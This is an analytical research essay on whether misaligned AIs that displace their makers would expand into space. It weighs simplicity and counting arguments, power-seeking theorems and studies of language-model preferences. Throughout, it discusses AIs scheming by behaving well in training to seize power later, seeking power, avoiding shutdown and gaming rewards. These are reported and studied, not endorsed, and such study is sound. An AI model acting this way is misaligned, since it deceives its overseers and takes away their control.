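Under the narrow rule, only the unlimited goal is expansionist, so the expansion share s is about 20%. If "stop at once" takes 22 bits instead of 18, its weight falls by a factor of 16 and s rises to about 79%. Using the broad rule instead changes s little in either case, because the two limited goals have so little weight.

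An AI that stops at once does not displace anybody, so it arguably should not be in the table. Without it, s is over 98%. But other modest goals may be just as short, and some would lead an AI to displace its makers. Suppose the 18-bit goal is instead to keep one's own reward signal at its maximum. An AI with this goal may get rid of anyone who could switch the signal off. Under the narrow rule, s is then still 20%, since the AI has no further use for distant stars. Under the broad rule, s could be 100% if expansion is worthwhile as insurance for all four AIs.

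The table also has only one goal of each kind, but in practice the number of goals of each length matters as much as the length, and many limits are possible. Suppose that 2 of the 6 extra bits in the goal limited in amount indicate that there is a limit, and the other 4 specify which of 16 limits it is. The 16 limited goals together then have a quarter of the weight of the unlimited one, rather than the sixty-fourth that a single limited goal has. With "stop at once" at 22 bits, this lowers s from 79% to 67%. The bits that specify a particular limit don't change the total weight of the limited goals, because each extra bit halves the weight of each goal but doubles the number of possible limits. Only the bits indicating that there is a limit reduce the total, and in a language where every goal must include whether it has a limit, that could be a single bit.

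This also weakens the argument about arbitrary sequences of actions. There are 10^1000 sequences of 1,000 actions. If the instruction "perform exactly the following sequence" takes 25 bits, including the bits that specify the sequence's length, all these goals together weigh as much as a single 25-bit goal, which is 1/32 of the weight of the unlimited goal in the table.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a related objection to Legg and Hutter's measure. It argues that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the entire score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. If the same were true of goals, the shortest ones would determine the expansion share. But each extra bit of length halves a goal's weight while allowing up to twice as many goals, so the long ones can still matter as a group.

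Some limits cost almost nothing. In the programming language Python, a utility function that counts the paperclips in a list of everything that exists can be written with the word `sum`:

`sum(is_paperclip(x) for x in world)`

Replacing `sum` with `any` makes the program return "true" if there is at least one paperclip and "false" otherwise, without changing the program's length. The `sum` version describes an AI that wants paperclips without limit. The `any` version describes an AI that wants a single paperclip, which is expansionist only under the broad rule. Specifying a limit of 4,817 paperclips, rather than one, would make the program longer.

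Other limits are too large to keep an AI from expanding into space. Suppose an AI wants 10^n paperclips of one gram each, where n is a two-digit number. The Sun has a mass of about 2 × 10^33 grams, so for 66 of the 90 possible values of n, the paperclips would have more mass than the Sun. Writing 10^99 takes no more digits than writing 10^10, so a preference for short descriptions doesn't favor small amounts.

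### The choice of language

All these lengths depend on the language in which we write the goals. We can run a program written in one language in another by adding an interpreter, a program that translates the first language into the second. If the original program for a goal is k bits long and the interpreter is c bits long, the goal's complexity in the second language is at most k + c. *Universal Intelligence* calls this property invariance and considers it a great advantage, because the same c works for every string. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* fixes one reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

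However, a difference of c bits can change a goal's weight by a factor of up to 2^c. In the toy example, a 4-bit change moved s from 20% to 79%. Even a remarkably short interpreter of 100 bits would allow weights to change by a factor of about 10^30. Unless one fixes the language, the theory gives no particular expansion share and barely narrows the range.

The constant matters less in Solomonoff's original use, which was predicting long sequences, because enough data will eventually outweigh any bad choice of language. We have no such stream of data about the goals of alien AIs, and those goals may be only a few dozen bits long. Carlsmith notes that people often ignore the constant when discussing complexity, and says it is not clear to him when that is safe.

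Researchers trying to measure intelligence have run into the same difficulty. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial". Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reports a proof that the machine can be chosen to suit any environment. He mentions a remedy suggested by Legg and Hutter, using the universal machine with the fewest states. This would stop people from designing a language to get the answer they want, but there is no obvious reason why the goals of AIs should follow the language of the smallest possible computer.

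Some people hope that simplicity is an objective feature of things, so that all reasonable languages ultimately agree on what is simple. Carlsmith calls this view "simplicity realism". He grants that different measures of complexity often give similar results, but he does not want to rely on simplicity realism. Without it, we have to ask which language is relevant to a misaligned AI's goals, and the plausible candidates differ in which goals have short descriptions.

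One candidate is the language of fundamental physics. Hydrogen is easy to describe in it, while a paperclip would take a very long program. The language also has no special name for the AI's home star. Picking out one of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars takes about 37 bits, so restricting a goal to the home star cuts its weight to about a hundred-billionth of what it was. But there are 100 billion such restricted goals, one for each star, and all but one would require the AI to leave home. In this language, then, restricting goals to one place does very little to reduce s.

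Measuring simplicity in the AI's own concepts could give the opposite result. Expressions such as "here", "now" and "my reward signal" may be among the shortest it has, because it uses them constantly. It might need to learn a lot of astronomy before it could represent a goal about all the matter in the universe. A goal about its immediate surroundings could then be shorter than an unlimited one, and the argument that limits make a goal longer would fail.

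### Carlsmith on the simplicity of goals

The weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that training sets, offer another way to measure length. Carlsmith calls an algorithm "parameter simple" if the network needs few of these numbers, or parameters, to encode it. He contrasts this with "re-writing simplicity", the length of the code we would get if we rewrote the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. He often prefers the measure based on parameters, because a network really does have a limited supply of them. (Whether training favours simple goals in this sense is an empirical matter.)

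Carlsmith asks whether training will produce "schemers", AIs that behave well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Many different long-term goals could motivate such a plan. Evan Hubinger, another researcher on AI risk, has argued that training can therefore select the simplest of these many goals if it produces a schemer, but has fewer goals to select from if it does not. The argument for expansion has the same structure, since it also relies on unlimited long-term goals having short descriptions.

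Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a model would save by having a simpler goal. A large language model with a trillion parameters knows many complex concepts, such as honesty. If it uses at most 1% of its parameters for at least 10,000 such concepts, each needs about a million parameters at most. A goal that left out one of these concepts would save no more than a millionth of the model's parameters.

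Even this overstates the difference, because an AI that understands the world has to represent these concepts whatever its goal is, and the goal only has to point to one of them. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but it isn't clear that someone who understands both needs more brain capacity to pursue it. If the network has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, a 50-bit label is enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal would save at most about 50 parameters compared with a typical one, or a twenty-billionth of the network.

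Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other AIs, but that the difference may be very small. It is small as a share of the network's capacity, but under the weighting 2^(−K), a difference of 50 bits would make the simplest goal 2^50 times (about a quadrillion times) as likely as the typical one. Both calculations are correct, but saving 50 parameters might hardly affect what training produces. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that training selects AIs with a probability proportional to their simplicity, and using 2^(−K) to predict what AIs want requires an assumption of that kind.

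There is also less reason to expect simplicity in goals than in beliefs. Patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learning system that prefers simple theories makes better predictions. But Carlsmith points out that unless some version of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for an AI to discover. A bias towards simple goals would then have to be a side effect of the bias towards simple theories, in the way that a person might prefer a simple morality without believing that any morality is correct.

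A very strong bias could also lead to odd goals, unrelated to what the AI was rewarded for. Suppose that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for an AI that already understands physics. Training that selected hard enough for simplicity could then produce an AI that wants hydrogen, even if its makers had only ever rewarded it for collecting gold coins. (Such an AI would be easy to see, because stars burn hydrogen and it would have a reason to put out every star it could reach.) Carlsmith doubts this prediction and finds it more natural that an AI trained on gold coins would end up wanting something connected with gold or with its own curiosity.

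His view of goals without time limits is similar. An AI that does not care when something happens might give up a lot to control distant galaxies, even if reaching them took millions of years. A goal that ignores time may be simpler than one that gives time a particular weight, but he thinks considerations like this are "fairly weak" and does not treat such goals as a strong default. Wanting as much profit as possible within a year is a long-term goal by the standards of training, but it would not lead an AI to travel to another star.

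Carlsmith also warns against using "simple" to mean "probable". Someone might call "the murderer is a man" a simpler hypothesis than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and mean only that it is more likely to begin with. Similarly, he thinks that some people who call schemers' goals simple mean that training can easily land somewhere in the large set of such goals, not that any particular goal in the set has a short description. When people use "simple" this way about expansionist goals, their argument from simplicity is another argument from counting.

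### A lower limit on the share

The weighting does rule out one extreme. If there is an expansionist goal with a description of k bits, that goal alone has a weight of at least 2^(−k). All the weights together add up to at most 1, so

s ≥ 2^(−k)

At least one AI in about a million is expansionist if k is 20, and at least one in about a billion if k is 30. Leaving out goals that would never lead an AI to displace its makers can only raise the expansionist share, as long as the expansionist goal stays in.

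We can use this bound without knowing the goal's Kolmogorov complexity. Any program that expresses the goal gives an upper limit on its complexity, and so a lower limit on its weight. In general nobody can calculate the exact complexity, because there is no reliable way to tell whether some shorter program would eventually finish and give the right answer.

How useful this lower limit on s is again depends on the language. Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words, according to Carlsmith, so we could give each word a 19-bit number. "Maximise hydrogen" would then take 38 bits, and s would be at least about one in 275 billion. We can raise this limit by counting other goals that begin with "maximise". If one word in a hundred names something that an AI could usefully make more of at other stars, the goals of maximising those things have a combined weight of about one in 50 million.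 In a language that has to build up every concept from particle physics, a goal about paperclips might take 10,000 bits, which would give a limit of 2^(−10,000), too small to be useful.

For short goals, though, the bound conflicts with the idea that practically no misaligned AI would expand. If M is the expected number of misaligned AIs, silence is unsurprising only if s is below about 3/M. The bound rules this out when M is above about 3 billion for k = 30, or above about 3 million for k = 20.

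By the same reasoning, s can be at most 1 − 2^(−j) if some goal of j bits would lead an AI to displace its makers and then stay at home. This limit hardly matters when M is large.

The lower limit implies this only if each AI's goal is drawn separately from the distribution. If all civilisations build AIs with much the same goal, a weight of one in a billion might instead mean that either practically all of these AIs want to expand, with a probability of one in a billion, or none do.

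## The case from the goals that training produces

Equal counting and simplicity weighting both assign weights to goals regardless of how an AI would come to have them. On a third view, a goal's weight should be the probability that training produces it. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters in small steps so that it scores better on certain tasks, and any goals it has result from those adjustments rather than from the developers' direct choice. If training almost never produces a certain goal, that goal gets little weight, no matter how many variants of it we can list or how briefly we can describe it.

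### Counting the ways to add

Belrose and Pope (2024) defend a view of this kind in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticize an argument by Carlsmith about schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training only to gain power later. According to the argument, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so we might expect training to produce one.

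Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument. A network has to learn a fairly specific function to do well on new problems. A network that only memorises its training problems can do anything on new ones, so there are far more functions that only memorise, and we might expect training to produce one of them.

They illustrate this with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to every training problem. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these gets at least half of the other problems right. (This last figure, like the other calculations in this section without a named source, is original to this report.) Yet networks trained on this task learn to add numbers they have not seen.

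The networks could have learned a function that fits the training data but does badly on everything else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this, and got nearly perfect scores on the training data and little better than chance on other data. These bad networks often lie close to the good ones that ordinary training produces. Ordinary training still doesn't produce the bad ones, so its results can't be a random sample of all the functions that fit the data.

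### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. A coin lands heads half the time only because people choose fair objects for tossing. If we applied the principle to all the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect it to end up tilted almost every time. The results also change with how we divide the possibilities, as they did for AIs that were confined within some number of light-years of home.

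The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the most fundamental variables, the ones that explain the others. That could justify counting goals if an AI stored its goal in one place and had separate machinery that pursued whatever goal was stored there. Belrose and Pope doubt that training builds AIs like this, because machinery able to pursue any goal must store a lot of information that is useless for the current one. They think an AI learns many habits, triggered by different situations, and that its "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour.

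In one example, a language model proposes surgical plans to a hospital, and a second program picks the plan that looks least likely to lead to a lawsuit. We might describe the system's goal as avoiding lawsuits, but having it consider vastly more plans would not lead it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. It would more likely pick a strange plan that happens to score well, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. For a system like this, there may be no fact about whether it "wants" one star or a whole galaxy. Whether it expands would depend on how its habits carry over to situations that never came up in training.

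Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. If they are right, there are fewer misaligned AIs than many people expect, so M is lower. Their estimate does not cover what share of misaligned AIs would expand into space.

### Replies to the parallel argument

Carlsmith replied that counting can be reasonable when we know very little. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, a Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. We then learn that last week, in a town with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, Bob played golf. Counting would have wrongly predicted a cinema, but that is little evidence that he avoids Chinese food. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to take memorisation seriously before anyone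 had tested it, and that the fact that it didn't occur need not count against scheming.

To get evidence against schemers, he says, we would have to find the property that makes training favour networks that generalise, and then show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers might have it too.

This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for expansion depend on our ignorance. If we count every restaurant equally, Bob has a 91% chance of having eaten Chinese food, but learning one fact about his tastes could reverse that. An estimate that s is 99%, if it is based on counting goals, could be reversed in the same way.

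Evan Hubinger, whose argument about simple goals Carlsmith had discussed, defended counting but said we should count settings of a network's parameters rather than functions, because more settings produce simple functions than complex ones. Suppose a network has 100 bits of parameters. If a function requires specific values for 20 of them, the other 80 can vary, so 2^80 settings produce it. If another function requires specific values for 50, only 2^50 settings produce it, so a random setting is about a billion times as likely to produce the first. Counting settings therefore gives simpler functions more weight, and it does not predict that networks will memorise their training data.

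Another participant in the discussion said that every measure needs a justification, but that under every measure that seems reasonable, an AI ends up caring about things other than human values. A sceptic answered that this seems to rule out the successes of deep learning as well. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and ran to the right. But putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, even though a vast number of strange goals would still have fitted the training data.

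The argument resumed in May 2026, when a forum post compared counting arguments to Bertrand's paradox. If we draw a random chord of a circle, the probability that it is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether we choose its endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint at random. The post's writer concluded that "random" has no definite meaning until we know how the sampling works. A critic answered that friendly AIs take up a tiny part of almost any space of possible AIs, unless we build very specific information into the probabilities. The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments. He pointed out that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection regularly produces legs.

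### Why misaligned does not mean expansionist

Even if the critic is right that AIs are misaligned under every reasonable measure, it doesn't follow that they are expansionist under all of them. A goal is misaligned if it differs from what the makers wanted. Few goals match what they wanted, so almost any measure gives nearly all its weight to misaligned goals.

An AI whose training misses the small target of aligned goals is misaligned, but not necessarily expansionist. "Fill the Galaxy with paperclips", "keep this building standing" and "hold my reward signal at its maximum" are all misaligned goals, but only the first is expansionist under the narrow rule. One measure over goals might give 99% of the weight to the first, and another might give 99% to the third. Misalignment would be practically certain under both measures, but the share of expansionist goals would be at least 99% under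 one and at most 1% under the other.

Thorstad distinguishes two kinds of severe misalignment. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so much that what it can feasibly achieve outweighs that harm. An AI of the first kind may remove its makers for something small, such as an undisturbed power supply. The second kind is more likely to be expansionist, because a goal that can outweigh the loss of a whole civilisation is often one whose value keeps growing with the resources devoted to it.

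### From reward to goals

In reinforcement learning, the network tries something, and the training algorithm receives a score for the result, called the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make behaviour that scored well more likely. Turner argues that reward therefore shapes how a network thinks and need not become its goal. Rewarding a robot for picking up litter may strengthen its routines for recognising litter, approaching it and putting it in a bin, and none of these routines has to refer to the reward.

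This led Turner to reject the relevance of his own power-seeking theorems, in which the reward function is the agent's goal. He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving them because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. His doubts concern scheming that arises by itself in systems nobody trained to be autonomous, so he did not conclude that AI is safe. He still worries about people who deliberately turn AIs into agents and give them large projects. Some alien civilisations would presumably do the same.

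Others think Turner goes too far. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* cites programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. These programs search directly for moves with a high reward and use the results to improve their learned instincts, which then guide the next search. The commenter expects AI to develop in this direction.

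If an AI wants reward for its own sake, it is expansionist only under the broad rule. If it wants something that was correlated with reward in training, whether it is expansionist depends on how the goal extends to new places. A litter robot that wants its own street to be clean has no use for another star, but one that wants to put as many pieces of litter in bins as possible could use the matter in a galaxy to make more litter and bins.

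Training does seem to favour simplicity of some kind. Chris Mingard and colleagues have compared trained networks with networks whose parameters were set at random and happened to fit the training data. Training and random sampling tend to favour the same functions, which are mostly simple. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), they argue that this bias is strong enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

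These results are about simple functions from inputs to outputs, which may not correspond to simple goals. Belrose and Pope note a related bias towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs do. They think it counts against scheming, since a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly once it sees a chance to escape. An AI that kept acquiring more of what it already acquired would not need to change abruptly, so the same bias might make open-ended acquisition more likely than betrayal, although nobody seems to have tested this.

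AIs can also pick up goals from text. Belrose and Pope argue that training shapes virtually all AIs to imitate some body of data, and that an AI will appear to pursue goals if the data contains behaviour that appears goal-directed. Human writing includes plans for settling the Galaxy and a great deal about people who are happy where they are. An alien AI would learn from alien writing, about which we know nothing. If AIs generally inherit their makers' attitude to space, the expansion share is close to the share of civilisations that would have expanded anyway. Replacing the makers with machines would then do little to explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

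### Whether training favours control

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended the power-seeking results to agents that don't choose optimally. An agent's decision-making is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its utility function or the reward used in training, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. In their version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once, get a cherry or get an apple. Swaps like those in the two-room example show that two-thirds of the variants of any utility function without ties favour staying alive.

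The tendency also appears if the agent picks an outcome at random, rather than the best one, and then steers towards it, because two of the three outcomes require survival. Pressing buttons at random, by contrast, would soon get the player killed. The tendency disappears if the agent always chooses death, whatever its settings. Turner has pointed out that imitation is not retargetable through a utility function either, since an imitator is biased towards the behaviour it copies.

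Turner and Tadepalli then consider training, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge as their example. An early algorithm called DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so no change in the rewards can teach it to leave. A better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If this algorithm stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that for most reward settings they will produce agents that seek power.

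For expansion into space, though, a home planet is like the first room. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards in places an agent never reaches during training cannot affect what it learns. If a civilisation trains its AI at home, swapping the rewards for outcomes at distant stars will not change the resulting AI. Their result would apply if the makers trained the AI in realistic simulations of space travel. Otherwise, whether the AI expands depends on how the goals it learned at home extend to places it has never been.

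Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, deal with unfamiliar situations. They suppose that training gives an agent some goal, represented by a reward function, under which everything it did in training was optimal. In CoinRun, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" meet this condition. A goal that meets it can assign any rewards to states the agent never visited in training.

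The agent then faces a new situation, in which it can shut down or carry on. For any compatible goal that makes shutting down the best choice, we can swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for another new state that the agent could reach and keep returning to. The agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly by carrying on, whereas before the swap it could collect it only once, by shutting down. The swap affects only states outside the training data, so the new goal is also compatible with training. If there are n suitable states, each goal that makes shutting down better has n corresponding goals that make carrying on better. So among the compatible goals that make one choice better than the other, at least n/(n + 1) make carrying on better, the same fraction as when we counted outcomes directly.

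The proof requires a finite number of states and rewards that are never negative. The agent must have no way back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. It must also be patient enough to value all its future visits to a suitable state more than a single immediate visit. If an AI discounts the future by 1% a year and can stay in a state once it gets there, the state can be up to about 460 years away, which is long enough to reach the nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light. For states 100,000 years away, the discount would have to be below about 0.009% a year.

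Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with equal probability for each. This is the principle of indifference again, and they list it among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax. If the assumption held, we could infer nothing about what an agent will value elsewhere from what it learned in training, just as knowing that a random function fits 992 sums doesn't help us predict its answer to the next one. But the CoinRun agent, which had learned the wrong goal, kept running to the right in new levels, as it had in training. It had carried over a pattern, and a case for expansion would have to show that the patterns agents carry over tend to be open-ended.

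*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a mechanism that doesn't rely on counting possible goals. The paper starts with an AI that has acquired a broad misaligned goal and understands that its supervisors penalise bad behaviour. The AI behaves well for as long as it expects them to notice if it doesn't, and the high rewards it gets reinforce the goal that motivated the good behaviour. Once the AI detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly.

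This gives broad goals a way to survive training, but it assumes that they arise in the first place. They might not have to arise often. Suppose that 10% of powerful AIs have broad goals and that half of these displace their makers, while only 1% of the AIs with narrow goals do. Of the AIs that displace their makers, about 85% then have broad goals. Only AIs that displace their makers matter for the filter, so the relevant expansion share may be much higher than the share among everything that training produces. (A goal can be broad enough to motivate taking over a planet and still not extend to other stars.)

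### How far trained goals go wrong

Thorstad doubts that training produces goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe. He accepts that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. One system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the red block's height, so it learned to stand the red block on end. He also accepts that goals can extend badly to new situations. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he says that no known example comes close to the misalignment needed for a catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems.

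He expects more capable systems, with broader training, to make fewer mistakes of this kind. To test this, he asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

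This is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power. A model can know which answer people consider right without being motivated by it, and a scheming model would give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. Mild failures in simple systems are also weak evidence about an AI that can plan around its supervisors. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a mechanism that would lead such an AI to behave well until supervision stopped mattering.

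If Thorstad is right about training, the main implication for the empty sky is that few AIs displace their makers. AI would then be a poor candidate for the filter, whatever share of those AIs would expand into space. This would not show that those few stay at home, because they would be the exceptions, in which training had gone badly wrong.

### Fatal to the makers but not expansionist

There are several ways in which training could produce AIs that end a civilisation but have little interest in the stars.

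An AI with short-term goals may have no reason to expand into space. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an agent has reason to transform the universe only if it cares enough about the distant future. Someone who wants to win a timed chess game should not leave it to gather resources for better chess. An AI that wanted the best possible results for the current year might seize every factory on its planet. It might then start again with the next year, and could continue this way for a billion years without launching a probe that would take 40 years to arrive.

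Goals can also be local. An AI trained to run a power grid might get rid of the people who kept interfering with it and then run the grid perfectly. It might still expand to protect the grid, but only if it planned far enough ahead to account for distant threats.

An AI might also lack a consistent goal. Grace lists reasons to expect goal-directed AIs, such as their economic value, but argues that goal-directedness comes in different forms and degrees. Like people, a system can pursue things in many situations without ranking all outcomes consistently, and this may be all its users need. We don't know how strongly training and markets push AIs towards greater consistency, or how much consistency an AI needs to be dangerous.

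Finally, an AI could kill its makers even if none of its goals required it. It might design a pathogen for a customer who misjudged the risk, or make a mistake while running the systems that a planet's food supply depends on. If the machines could not maintain themselves afterwards, they would stop working within decades, and nothing would be left to expand. Garrett's explanation of the silence requires this outcome nearly every time.

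Machines that survive have a very long time to leave. An AI with inconsistent goals might have only a one-in-a-million chance of launching a self-copying probe in any given year. Over ten million years, the chance that it launches at least one is more than 99.99%. To keep that chance below 1%, the yearly chance would have to stay below about one in a billion. An AI that cares little about the stars is therefore likely to reach them if it lasts long enough and launching takes few resources, unless something in its goals or design consistently prevents it.

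## What present AI systems show about the reach of trained goals

The only trained AIs that anyone can examine are our own. Most of the relevant studies concern language models, which developers train to predict text and then train further to be useful assistants. None of these models could displace its makers, but researchers have measured some properties of their preferences that bear on expansion. An AI is more likely to spread through space if its goal stays the same in new situations, if more resources always serve that goal better, and if it cares about results that are decades or millennia away. (Calculations in this section are original unless they come from a named source.)

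### Stable rankings

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large language models already have something like a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 models, many times over, which of two outcomes they would prefer. From the answers they fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of a model choosing x over y is

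P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that Mazeika and colleagues sampled, compared with a quarter for a model choosing at random. The fitted utilities for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or placed them in the middle of a long programming task. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, although this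 doesn't show that they would resist such a change.

These results depend on how researchers treat a common order effect. When a model has no clear preference between two options, it may choose whichever comes first, even when the researcher swaps them. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference and average over both orders, which makes the utilities fit much better. That reading is sensible, but the averaging removes one kind of inconsistency before they measure consistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes instead that a single model has several rankings and that its choices are a mixture of them.

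Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found partly consistent preferences when they asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, but the strength of a model's preference could change if the options were reordered or if a third was added that was clearly worse than one of the others. This mostly affected choices between options the model valued about equally.

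The most serious criticism is that a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in the same way, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. Other models judged the entries without being shown which outcome was at stake.

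The work models did for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When urged to make an effort, they produced work that won 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better. They did worse when success would fund something generally harmful.

No one has shown that the rankings in the fitted utilities guide a model's own decisions over a long project, and settling other stars would require a preference that directs action for centuries. A defender of the utilities could say that developers train assistants to work equally well for any cause, and that the rankings might still guide decisions a model makes for itself.

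### Misalignment with human themes

Fine-tuning, a brief period of further training, can change the aims that a language model expresses. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code.

According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the effect was. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it.

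The model trained to write insecure code came to resemble a villain, a familiar human type. A vast number of strange goals are compatible with writing insecure code, and if training picked one at random, we would expect it to be meaningless to us, such as a preference for answers with a prime number of commas.

There is some evidence that this type was already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity, present before fine-tuning, underlie the misaligned behaviour. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning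 helps predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. It criticises Betley and colleagues' practice of summarising misalignment as a single rate, because two models with the same rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways.

The experiments suggest that misaligned aims in language models cluster around themes in human writing, which counts against treating all possible goals as equally likely for these models. But villains in that writing may want anything from a rival's money to a galactic empire, and none of these experiments measured how much it would take to satisfy the models' aims.

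Clustering also means that different models are not independent samples. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. If one such model had the goal of expanding into space, others trained on similar text might well have it too.

### More or enough

Whether an AI should risk what it has for more depends on the shape of its utility function. Suppose an AI controls one star and could try to take over 100 billion others, but would lose half of its resources if it failed. If its utility is proportional to its resources, the attempt is worthwhile even with a one in 200 billion chance of success. If its utility rises with the logarithm of its resources, each doubling is worth the same amount, and the chance has to be at least 2.7%. If its utility is −1/x, where x is its resources, more is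 always better but utility never reaches zero, and the chance has to be above 50%.

When Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives saved or the amount of someone's wellbeing, a logarithmic curve often fitted the models' utilities very closely. They dropped the cases in which it fitted badly. A logarithm grows without limit, but a good fit over the amounts they tested doesn't rule out that the utilities level off at larger amounts.

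*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes curves that also flatten sharply. Nine models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. The ratings grew in proportion to the amount of money raised to an exponent between 0.01 and 0.37. With the highest exponent, ten times the money is rated about 2.3 times as good, and with the lowest, only 2% better. The sums are tiny, though, and a model asked about feelings may just be describing how people react to money.

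When choosing between gambles, by contrast, newer OpenAI models come close to valuing tokens in proportion to their number. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number guaranteed. Someone who values tokens proportionally would switch to the guaranteed amount at about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, while the newer GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfectly neutral towards risk. They suspect that newer models calculate the expected number of tokens. A model that does this treats twice as many tokens as twice as good, however large the number.

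When the gambles were in dollars, the newer models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average value, with equal probability, and raised the average from $10 to $10 million. At the highest stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol would accept a guaranteed sum about 8% below the average in place of the gamble. The discount was roughly 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the average at all stakes.

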